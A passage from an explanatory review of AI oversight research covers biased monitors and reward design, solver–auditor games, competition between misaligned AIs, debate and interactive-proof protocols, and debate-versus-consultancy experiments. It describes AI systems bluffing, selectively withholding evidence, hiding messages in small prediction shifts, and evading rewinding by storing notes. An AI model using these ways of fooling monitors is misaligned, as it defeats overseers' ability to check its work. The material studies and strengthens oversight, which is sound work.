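Without a known curve, the overseer must work out two biases from one observation, the disagreement. A gap of 0.4 also fits biases of 0.2 and −0.2, in which case the penalties in the last row would leave both halls about 0.1 degrees too cold. If both agents had a bias of 0.3, they would agree and the rewards would correct nothing. Bergemann and colleagues leave the best rewards for this case as an open problem. This case is probably the usual one for language models, since an overseer who trains two models towards opposite goals may know the signs of their biases but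 is unlikely to know the ratio.

A second evaluator can help even if it has the same bias as the first. Bergemann and colleagues also analyse peer scoring, which rewards each agent's report according to how well it fits the other's. Suppose two reviewers both want every code change approved, half the changes are sound, and exactly one reviewer finds the flaw in each flawed change. The overseer uses one reward to cancel their preference for approval and also rewards them through peer scoring.

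| A reviewer's report | Score if the other reports no flaw | Score if the other reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

A reviewer who has found a flaw knows that the other hasn't, so if the other is honest, telling the truth earns 1 and lying earns 7/9. A reviewer who has found nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other has found nothing either, so the average reward is 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying.

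Dishonest outcomes can also be stable. If one reviewer always reports a flaw and the other never does, neither gains by changing strategy, and the company rejects everything. The scores also depend on the overseer knowing what each reviewer believes about the other.

### One monitor with three kinds of authority

The single-monitor model has one strong agent and one weaker monitor. The monitor knows the agent's bias, for example from reading the agent's written reasoning, but doesn't know the right temperature. The monitor has a bias of its own, *w*, and the overseer has to decide how much authority to give the monitor.

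In the simplest option, binary approval, the monitor either lets the agent choose freely or imposes a default of 20.5 °C. The default has an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083, because the right temperature varies from day to day. An agent with a bias of 0.3 has a loss of 0.09 if it chooses freely, so the default is slightly better for the overseer. A monitor with a bias of +0.1 still approves the agent, because by its own standard the agent is only 0.2 degrees too warm. A monitor with a bias of −0.1 imposes the default, because by its standard the agent is 0.4 degrees too warm.

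The second option is to let the monitor limit what the agent may do. If the agent is biased toward higher temperatures, the best limit is a maximum temperature. An unbiased monitor would set this maximum at 20.7 °C, a monitor with a bias of +0.1 would set it at 20.9 °C, and one with a bias of −0.1 would set it at 20.5 °C.

Under reward design, the monitor chooses the agent's rewards. A monitor with a bias of +0.1 sets a reward that falls by 0.4 for each extra degree. This lowers the agent's choice by 0.2 degrees and leaves it 0.1 degrees too warm, as the monitor prefers. A monitor with a bias of −0.1 makes the reward fall twice as fast, and the agent's choice ends up 0.1 degrees too cold.

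The overseer's expected losses with an agent whose bias is 0.3 are as follows.

| Monitor's authority | Monitor's bias +0.1 | No bias | Monitor's bias −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary approval | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Permission limits | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.069 |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

Under binary approval, a monitor that leans against the agent is better than one that leans the same way, but only because this agent should be rejected. An agent with a bias of 0.2 should be approved, since its loss of 0.04 is less than half the default's loss, but a monitor with a bias of −0.2 would still reject it.

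Under permission limits, the counter-biased monitor does slightly worse because its cap is too low. With a cap of 20.5 °C, the agent chooses 20.5 on every day when the right temperature is above 20.2, so most of its knowledge goes unused. Under reward design, the direction of the monitor's bias doesn't matter, because the agent replaces its own bias with the monitor's and a 0.1-degree error is equally bad in either direction.

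Reward design can be the wrong choice because it passes the monitor's bias on to the agent, even if the agent had none. Suppose the monitor's bias is +0.1 and the agent has either a bias of 0.3 or no bias. The model's formulas imply that binary approval has the lowest expected loss if the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%, permission limits are best between 9% and 12%, and reward design is best above that. An overseer who trusts the agent more should therefore give a biased monitor less authority over it.

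### When the monitor's bias is unknown

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of reward schedules that works even if the overseer knows only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the agent's bias, and the overseer applies the schedule that cancels a bias of that size. A monitor with a bias of +0.1 has an incentive to report an agent's bias of 0.3 as 0.2, which would leave the agent 0.1 degrees too warm.

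To remove the monitor's incentive to report falsely, every schedule also permits two absurd temperatures, for example 19.2 and 21.8 °C. Their rewards are set so that the agent prefers one of them only after a false report, and then only on some days. If the monitor reports 0.2, the agent chooses 21.8 whenever the right temperature is above 20.9. This raises the monitor's expected loss from 0.010 to about 0.056, so it does better to tell the truth. The agent then chooses the right temperature, and the overseer's loss is zero.

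The scheme punishes honest mistakes as well as lies. If the monitor underestimates the agent's bias by 0.05, the agent chooses 21.8 on 5% of days and the overseer's loss is about 0.036. Under ordinary reward design, the same mistake by a monitor with a bias of ±0.1 would cause a loss of at most 0.0225. An overseer would need a very accurate monitor to justify leaving such temptations in place.

### Competition between AIs with different biases

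An overseer may also have to rely on AI systems whose rewards other companies set. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user can do as well with several misaligned AIs as with one perfectly aligned AI. They require some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, with no negative weights, to match the user's utility up to a constant and an error of at most ε. These averages form the convex hull of the AIs' utilities.

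Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model scores treatments on quality but adds a bonus for its own company's drug. If every company has a model, the average score includes the same bonus for every drug, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would. But biases that all the models share don't cancel. No company adds a bonus for exercise, so the average still overrates drugs when exercise is the best treatment.

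The two temperature agents satisfy the condition exactly. If the agent with a bias of 0.3 gets a weight of 1/4 and the agent with a bias of −0.1 gets 3/4, their weighted average bias is zero, and the weighted average of their squared losses equals the overseer's loss plus a constant. Two agents that are both biased toward warmer temperatures can't satisfy the condition. Two advocates who care only about winning approval or rejection can't satisfy it either, because no weighted average of their utilities depends on whether the code is harmful. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover debaters rewarded only for the verdict.

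In the proof, each company commits to how its model will converse, and the user learns how each model behaves and responds as well as possible. If any one company switched to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned model, the user would learn the best action, whichever company it was. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, so the weighted average of the companies' utilities would be no higher if the user learned the best action. That average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant, so the user's utility must already be within 2ε of what an aligned model would provide. The user doesn't need to know the weights for this to hold.

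Collina and colleagues also prove the result for a user who tests all the models and then picks one. That version holds even if an aligned model couldn't convey the best action.

However, the companies have to take each other into account. In one example, a judge believes a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor's AI prefers convictions, especially of the guilty, and the defence's AI prefers acquittals, especially of the innocent. If each AI acts as though the judge will hear from nobody else, the prosecutor's AI reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence's AI reports "innocent" for all the innocent and half the guilty. The judge then gets a third of the verdicts wrong, the same share as with no reports from either AI. If each AI instead responds to the other, every equilibrium leads to the right verdict.

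Collina and colleagues tested whether a suitable average is likely to exist. They created 100 slightly different raters by giving a language model 100 reworded versions of one prompt, then looked for the weighted average of the raters that best matched a target. This weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single rater on ethical judgements, and 71% to 75% less on film ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single rater on the films. The test on ethical judgements was easier because its target was the same model with the original prompt, while the target for the films was human ratings.

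Collina and colleagues then simulated small games in which up to six AIs, represented by tables of utilities, competed to be chosen by one user. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theory guarantees. In most of the games, adding a second AI brought a significant improvement. The simulations didn't include language models, so they don't show that real models would find these equilibria. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can be hard to compute even in simpler games, and that their user draws perfect inferences from all of the models' messages.

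### What one misaligned agent can offer

Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a single AI in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. Their model can describe a reviewer that knows which changes in a batch are harmless and wants the overseer to approve as many changes as possible. The overseer wants to make as few errors as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. The reviewer commits in advance to how it will report.

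Suppose each change independently has a 30% chance of being harmless. Without advice, the overseer rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. The reviewer's best policy is to recommend approval for every harmless change and for three-sevenths of the harmful ones. Half the changes it recommends are then harmless, which is just enough for the overseer to follow the advice. The overseer is still right 70% of the time, but all the errors are now misses instead of false alarms.

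The overseer can benefit if the changes are related, because the reviewer can't mislead it about each one separately. But Yachbes and Tardos prove that a reviewer using its best policy never removes more than half the errors the overseer would make alone. The number of correct verdicts can therefore rise by at most 50%. The largest rise in their examples is about 26%, in a case with six related changes.

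This bound applies to a particular task, so it doesn't measure how much competition adds in general. Adding a second reviewer whose goal is to maximize rejections wouldn't satisfy the convex-hull condition either, since neither reviewer's goal depends on which changes are harmful.

An overseer with only one agent can still choose how it will respond to reports. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev 2026) studies an agent whose messages are cheap talk and who wants the same thing whatever the facts. For example, the agent may always want more access to a company's systems, whether or not it would use the access safely. If the overseer commits fully to a rule, the agent may send uninformative messages, and the overseer must act on them anyway. The agent can also send uninformative messages if the overseer commits to nothing, so neither approach guarantees a better result than having no report.

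Partial commitment can do better. Suppose a fixed rule decides half the cases, giving full access to an agent that reports "safe" and none to one that reports "unsafe". A person who knows how the agent tends to report decides the other half. In the only equilibrium where the agent uses both messages, safe agents report "unsafe" and unsafe agents report "safe". An unsafe agent gets full access from the rule and none from the person, and a safe agent gets the reverse, so neither gains by changing its report, and the person always learns whether the agent is safe.

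The rule makes the wrong decision every time in this example, but better rules exist. When the agent knows only one of two possible facts, Iakovlev shows that the overseer's worst equilibrium can be about as good as the best outcome any mechanism allows. This guarantee is incomplete because it excludes equilibria in which the agent always sends the same message, and none of these mechanisms can prevent those.

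Another option is to limit what the AI can influence. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may be fully aligned with its user or fully opposed. In one example, a doctor knows that 40% of patients need a treatment, and gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated wrongly. The AI receives a patient attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. An aligned AI may identify exactly the patients who need treatment, for an average gain of 0.4. An opposed AI can claim that two-thirds of the larger group need it, which is consistent with the known total of 40%. If the doctor then treats that whole group and nobody in it needs treatment, the average loss is 0.6. The possible harm is smaller when the attribute picks out a smaller group. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out 1% of all patients, an opposed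 AI can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly.

### Why an auditor stops looking

Rewards can also stop working as the agents learn. In the solver–auditor game from *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a solver gains something by bluffing when it doesn't know the answer, and an auditor decides whether to check. If *p* is the share of good answers, the auditor's expected gain from a check is

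(1 − *p*)*r*_catch − *p* *r*_fp − *r*_audit,

where *r*_catch is the reward for catching a bad answer, *r*_fp is the penalty for a false alarm, and *r*_audit is the cost of checking.

Suppose these are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The expected gain from checking is then 0.15 when half the answers are good and zero when 60% are good. If 99% are good, as with the 1,000 code changes, each check loses about 0.59 on average. The reward for a catch would have to be about 60 to make checking worthwhile.

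If the solver never bluffs, the auditor has a reason to stop checking, which makes bluffing safe again. Once the solver bluffs, checking becomes worthwhile, and the cycle starts over. In the game's only equilibrium, the solver sometimes bluffs and the auditor sometimes checks, but learning agents may not settle there.

Harsher penalties for the solver don't reduce bluffing in this equilibrium. Suppose a bluff gains the solver 0.5, which it keeps even when caught, and the penalty for getting caught is 2. The auditor then checks 25% of answers. If the penalty rises to 5, the auditor checks only 10%. In both cases 40% of the answers are bad, because that share depends only on the auditor's rewards. Adding auditors may not help much either, since each can leave the checking to the others. A classifier that no longer learns from its rewards won't learn to check less, but it also can't adapt to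 a solver that learns to get past it.

The proposed remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training. In an experiment with a small coding model, the solver either wrote a program or declined, and the auditor tried to write a test that the program would fail. A controller repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair performed on separate problems. The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards.

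On a separate benchmark, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But the first solver declined far more often there and solved fewer problems overall, so much of the improvement may come from extra caution. Each method had only one training run, and these figures measure the solver's mistakes, not how often the auditor checked.

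## What a limited judge can verify with one prover or two

In most of the economic models above, the judge draws every correct inference from what it hears, however much calculation that takes. Since 1985, computer scientists have studied a judge with limited computing power, called a verifier, and an evaluator, called a prover, that has far more computing power and may lie. They ask which claims the verifier can check, and whether a second prover on the opposite side helps.

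### What each arrangement can reach

Suppose a prover claims that two wines taste different, and the judge can't tell them apart. The judge tosses a coin to choose one of the wines, pours it out of the prover's sight and asks which it is. If the wines differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, the prover has to guess, and its chance of 20 right answers in a row is about one in a million, so a run like that convinces the judge that the wines differ.

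This is a simple interactive proof. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) explains for newcomers the two conditions such a proof must meet. Completeness means some prover can convince the judge of any true claim with high probability. Soundness means no prover can convince the judge of a false claim, except with small probability. If the claim is that a code change is safe, completeness limits false alarms and soundness limits misses.

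Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them without help. P contains the problems it can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. PSPACE puts that limit on memory instead of time, so a problem in PSPACE may take 2ⁿ steps. EXP allows exponential time with no separate limit on memory, and it contains all of PSPACE and probably more.

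| Whom the judge questions | What it can verify |
|---|---|
| Nobody | About P |
| One prover | PSPACE |
| Two opposed provers who argue in public | PSPACE |
| Two opposed provers who send private messages | EXP |

In a public debate, each side hears everything the other says, so working out who wins under optimal play is like solving a board game with a limited number of moves. A computer can do that by trying one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory, so public debate stays within PSPACE. When messages are private, a prover doesn't know what its opponent has told the judge, so it can't fit its lies to the opponent's answers. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, credits Feige and Kilian with showing that the judge can then verify any problem in EXP. They also showed that the judge is limited to problems in PSPACE if it can put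 only one round of questions to the two provers.

A public opponent therefore doesn't expand what the judge can verify in principle, at least in pure mathematics, but it can greatly reduce the work of checking.

### Narrowing a dispute by halves

A computation starts with 7 and, at each step, multiplies by 3 and keeps the last two digits. Alice claims the result after eight steps is 17. Bob says she is wrong. Both can run the computation, but the judge has time to check only one step.

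| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 7 | 21 | 63 | 89 | 67 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Alice's value | 7 | 21 | 63 | 89 | 67 | 1 | 13 | 39 | 17 |

Alice has to state the value halfway through, at step 4, and says 67. Bob knows this is right, so he disputes the second half. Alice gives 13 for step 6. Bob knows it should be 3, so he disputes steps 5 and 6. She gives 1 for step 5, which is right, so only step 6 is left to check. The judge multiplies 1 by 3, gets 3 instead of 13, and rules against her.

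If Alice's result is false, one half of the computation always starts with a right value and ends with a wrong one, so an honest Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice is honest, every step he can pick will pass. *n* halvings are enough for 2ⁿ steps, so a million steps take only 20. The computation can be very long, but its memory must be fairly small because Alice has to write it out at each midpoint, and these limits define PSPACE.

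Refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti and colleagues studied in the early 2010s, applies this idea to rented computers. A customer sends the same job to two servers. If the answers differ, the customer narrows the dispute to a single step and runs that step. The customer gets the right answer if at least one server is honest, even if the customer doesn't know which. If both servers return the same wrong answer, the customer accepts it.

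### Bringing in human judgement

The disputed step can also be a question for a person, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. The standard one-prover method can't handle such questions because it turns the whole computation into an algebraic formula and tests the formula at random points, most of which don't correspond to any real input. A person can't judge a clause that lies seven tenths of the way from clause 3 to clause 4. Debate still works for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement, although the one-prover theorem is false for them, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes.

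In the debates that Irving and colleagues analysed in 2018, an honest debater might have to run an exponentially long computation, which no real model could do. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the task itself, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task with *T* steps and memory *S*, the judge's work grows roughly as *S* log *T*, compared with *S*² for the best one-prover protocol known in 2023. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a task with a million bits of memory and a billion steps would take the judge about 30 million operations instead of a trillion. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

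Cross-examination makes the judge's work easier still. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so in another version, Alice predicts how people will answer. In one example, two models review studies of caffeine and learning. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge polls people, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three-quarters.

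The number of human answers needed to settle one dispute depends on *K*, which measures how much a small shift in those answers can change the final result. The number is constant for a given *K*, but even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers with the constants in the published protocol. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical version could surely use fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't establish how many fewer. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that Alice can write out an argument a person could in principle check from beginning to end.

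People take part only during training. Once the models are in use, the first model's answer stands unless the second points out a flaw, so the second works much like a single checker with a veto.

In the later paper *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the output of every gate in a million-gate circuit. Bob needs about 20 bits to name a faulty gate, and the judge then reads three more, the gate's output and its two inputs. In general the judge reads at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits for a circuit of *m* gates, so a circuit with a billion billion gates would need only about 63. They also prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But they assume debaters have unlimited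 computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters sometimes can't find the error in a false argument. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than the age of the universe. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he doesn't know which one to dispute. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice wins the debate.

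Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after such arguments had appeared in experiments. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making Alice write out her whole argument. For a code change, she would have to document why every piece of the code works, which would remove much of the saving from examining only the disputed parts.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose another answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If she gets the direction right, her reward is proportional to his error. In the last round, human judgement replaces his estimates as the standard.

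In the large-number example, suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably pick a true subclaim, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. She can no longer win by relying on a flaw that neither of them can find, and in general Bob needs only a moderate multiple of her computing power to compete with her.

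The multiple is moderate only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time. Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, so the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion herself, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose that a drug works if most studies support it. If two-thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one mistake is enough, so ρ is 50.

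Prover–estimator debate rejects a true claim when the only arguments for it are unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones. Its protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability. The protocol is therefore an opposed pair with a cautious default, which rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

Its rewards may also be too small to train on. When rewards are scaled so that the last round gives at most 1, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, that is 1/4,096. The guarantee against a false claim also holds only on average across questions, and Bob may need a different strategy for each of Alice's. An early version of the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which the current version corrects.

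*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes the last two weaknesses. Bob wins at once if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. If it isn't too sensitive, he picks one subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her claim, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one of these by picking at random from the papers she counts. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does.

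However, Bob may need many attempts to catch Alice. If the debate goes three levels deep and he has a 1/4 chance of success at each level, he catches her in one debate out of 64 on average, and needs about 293 debates to catch her with 99% probability. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 bottom-level claims in a tree where every claim splits into 99. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same problem if it treats human judgement as a black box.

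Bob needs no special knowledge to use this strategy. He calculates his sampling odds from Alice's statements and the agreed rule for combining them, so a judge with enough computing power could draw the sample without him. Without further knowledge he is doing spot checks, so his value as an opponent here depends on what he knows. If he knows where the lie is, he can win in a single debate.

### Spot checks on a single prover

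Debate also assumes that one of the two models will argue for the truth, and that it is as capable as its opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and return to a single prover. No single-prover method can work for every task that involves human judgement, because if the result depends on every one of a million human answers, the judge has to check them all. But spot checks are enough if the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong.

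The prover first lists every question for a human along with its answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that the prover can't change it later. The prover then proves that these answers lead to its result. The judge asks a person to check a random sample of the answers. If the result stays correct with up to 5% of the answers wrong, a false result requires more than 5% to be wrong. Checking 40 answers would then miss all the wrong ones at most 13% of the time, and checking 90 at most 1%, however long the list is.

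An overseer can also use its control over the computer that runs the model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) has the judge save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model can't adapt an answer to earlier questions because it has no record of them. This removes the need for the fingerprint, so the guarantee no longer depends on cryptography and holds even against a model with unlimited computing power. Rewinding also reduces the work an honest model must do to prove its result. The method fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the judge doesn't rewind.

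In a preliminary test, the prover had to justify computations that consulted an image classifier, standing in for the human, up to 67 million times. The judge consulted it a median of about 76 times. The judge took an eighth of the time needed to run the largest computation directly, but direct computation was faster when there were fewer than about seven million consultations. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. So few checks can achieve that error rate only if the computation tolerates a very large share of wrong answers, probably around 30%. Few real tasks are likely to tolerate that many.

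### Accepting only on passed checks

These protocols assume that the judge carries out its checks correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption for a person reviewing a language model's answer. The person may ask for explanations, but only passed checks count towards acceptance, so a persuasive argument alone doesn't help the model. The person rejects the answer if any check fails or if time runs out before enough checks have passed. This makes the protocol a single cautious checker with a proven limit on misses.

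Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number. If the person wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a false claim, the evidence has to reach 20.

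Some claims allow very efficient checks. For example, a randomised test exposes a wrong answer to a large matrix multiplication at least half the time, so *q* is 1/2. The table assumes that the model always answers the person's questions properly.

| Checks performed correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

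Each extra check makes the person less likely to miss a false claim but gives them another chance to reject a true one by mistake. The risk of such mistakes rises quickly when people are tired or the checks are hard. Splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the added chances for error.

Random checks can also take more work than checking everything. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser checking whether a schedule meets a list of requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If there are 100 requirements and a bad schedule may break only one, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 299 random checks to pass to reach the threshold, but checking the whole list takes only 100. As with the robust tasks, sampling saves work only when a false claim can be detected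 in many places.

Zhang and colleagues have tested the approach only with a second language model in place of the person, so the human error rates are still unknown.

### What else the judge learns

All these guarantees concern the verdict, so a prover can meet them and still influence what the judge believes about other things. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe by choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. The verdict is right, and every statement may be true. Similarly, an AI reviewer that has found several fatal flaws in a code change could always report the one that makes a particular engineer look careless.

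Holland and colleagues measure this effect in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice predicts human answers. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, so she can shift every prediction slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact. With *K* = 1, a shift of less than 1/2,400 has almost no effect on her chance of winning. One such shift reveals almost nothing, but the total information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. At that size, Alice would need on the order of six million steps to reveal most of the hidden fact. She would need fewer steps in a task with looser tolerances.

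The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge not only a single prediction but also a shift in one direction across Alice's recent predictions. The judge then compares the average of those predictions with human answers. Random errors largely cancel over many steps while a steady shift doesn't, so a longer window of predictions reveals a smaller shift. An honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, but an Alice whose shift is large enough for the window to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The window has to cover at least 256 steps to guarantee that a shift of 1/2,400 is detected, and the judge has to check human answers for all of them.

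The remedy works only against a steady drift. If Alice alternated between high and low predictions in a pattern known to the reader, the average would not reveal it. The remedy also wouldn't stop the debater in the bridge example, who reports accurately but selects which true evidence to present. A judge who draws checks at random from a fixed list, as the conference organiser does, leaves the prover less room to select evidence.

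## Experiments on judging with one adviser or two

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the debaters argue well and the judge carries out checks correctly. The language models and people used in experiments do neither reliably. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge may ask it questions.

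The early results depended largely on what the judge could see. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. The first tests on hard reading-comprehension questions, published in 2022, found that short debates didn't make people more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges answered correctly up to 88% of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker language models as judges and added mathematics and code tasks. In those tests, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

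### A lone adviser who is wrong half the time

Experimenters usually tell the consultant which answer to defend, and assign it the wrong one half the time. A judge who always trusts this adviser is right 50% of the time. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer. Zhang and colleagues note that consultancy's poor results in the 2023 and 2024 studies come from this set-up, so we can infer little from them about a lone adviser that is usually right.

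*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) shows how much judges' accuracy can depend on whether a single adviser defends the truth. Its 68 participants judged claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. With a single adviser, or consultant, they were right in 60.0% of sessions overall. Combining the subgroups gives about 84% when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it didn't. Before hearing the consultant, the judges had been right slightly more than 60% of the time in both cases.

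If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and judges had reacted the same way, the judges would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with 70.1% with debate. Judges would be equally accurate under the two protocols if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. These are rough estimates, because judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, including when it was wrong.

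A lone adviser can also leave out evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* points out that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. By far the most common error under consultancy was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Under debate, most wrong verdicts came about because the debater defending the correct answer performed poorly, especially in choosing quotations.

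Some researchers let the adviser choose which answer to argue for, a setup they call open consultancy. The judge may then simply defer to the adviser. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that judges followed the adviser's choice less often when an opponent argued against it, so rewards based on their verdicts would be less likely to reinforce wrong answers.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this problem on 192 people. Each participant answered four questions, with two possible answers each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a model before giving a final answer. They knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model.

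Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75%. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though participants who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and there was no sign in the tests that the arguments helped them tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Greater distrust of everything the model said could explain their better results on those questions, so the opposing arguments may have helped mainly by making participants more cautious.

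In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people checked a model's answers by researching them online. They became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues avoid the problems of forced lies and hidden texts. A model called the proposer writes its own solution to a problem, and a weaker model, which sees the whole problem and solution, judges whether the solution is right. The proposer defends its solution alone under consultancy, while under debate a critic joins in and may agree or disagree. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

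The main measure is macro-F1. For wrong solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. They combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for correct solutions. In the running example, an overseer that approves all 1,000 code changes is right 99% of the time but has a macro-F1 of about 0.50, because its score on the 10 harmful changes is zero.

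Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points over consultancy in three of the five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in one of the three pairings where debate helped was 7.3 points, the figure Elasky and colleagues trust more. The table lists those three pairings first and gives misses, then false alarms, as percentages of all verdicts.

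| Debater and judge | Judge sees only the answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
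| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

In the first three pairings, misses dropped, as mentioned in the first section, while false alarms stayed roughly flat. Since most solutions were right, the drop looks larger among the wrong ones alone. In the first pairing, about 26% of solutions were wrong, and the judge endorsed about 61% of these under consultancy and 33% under debate.

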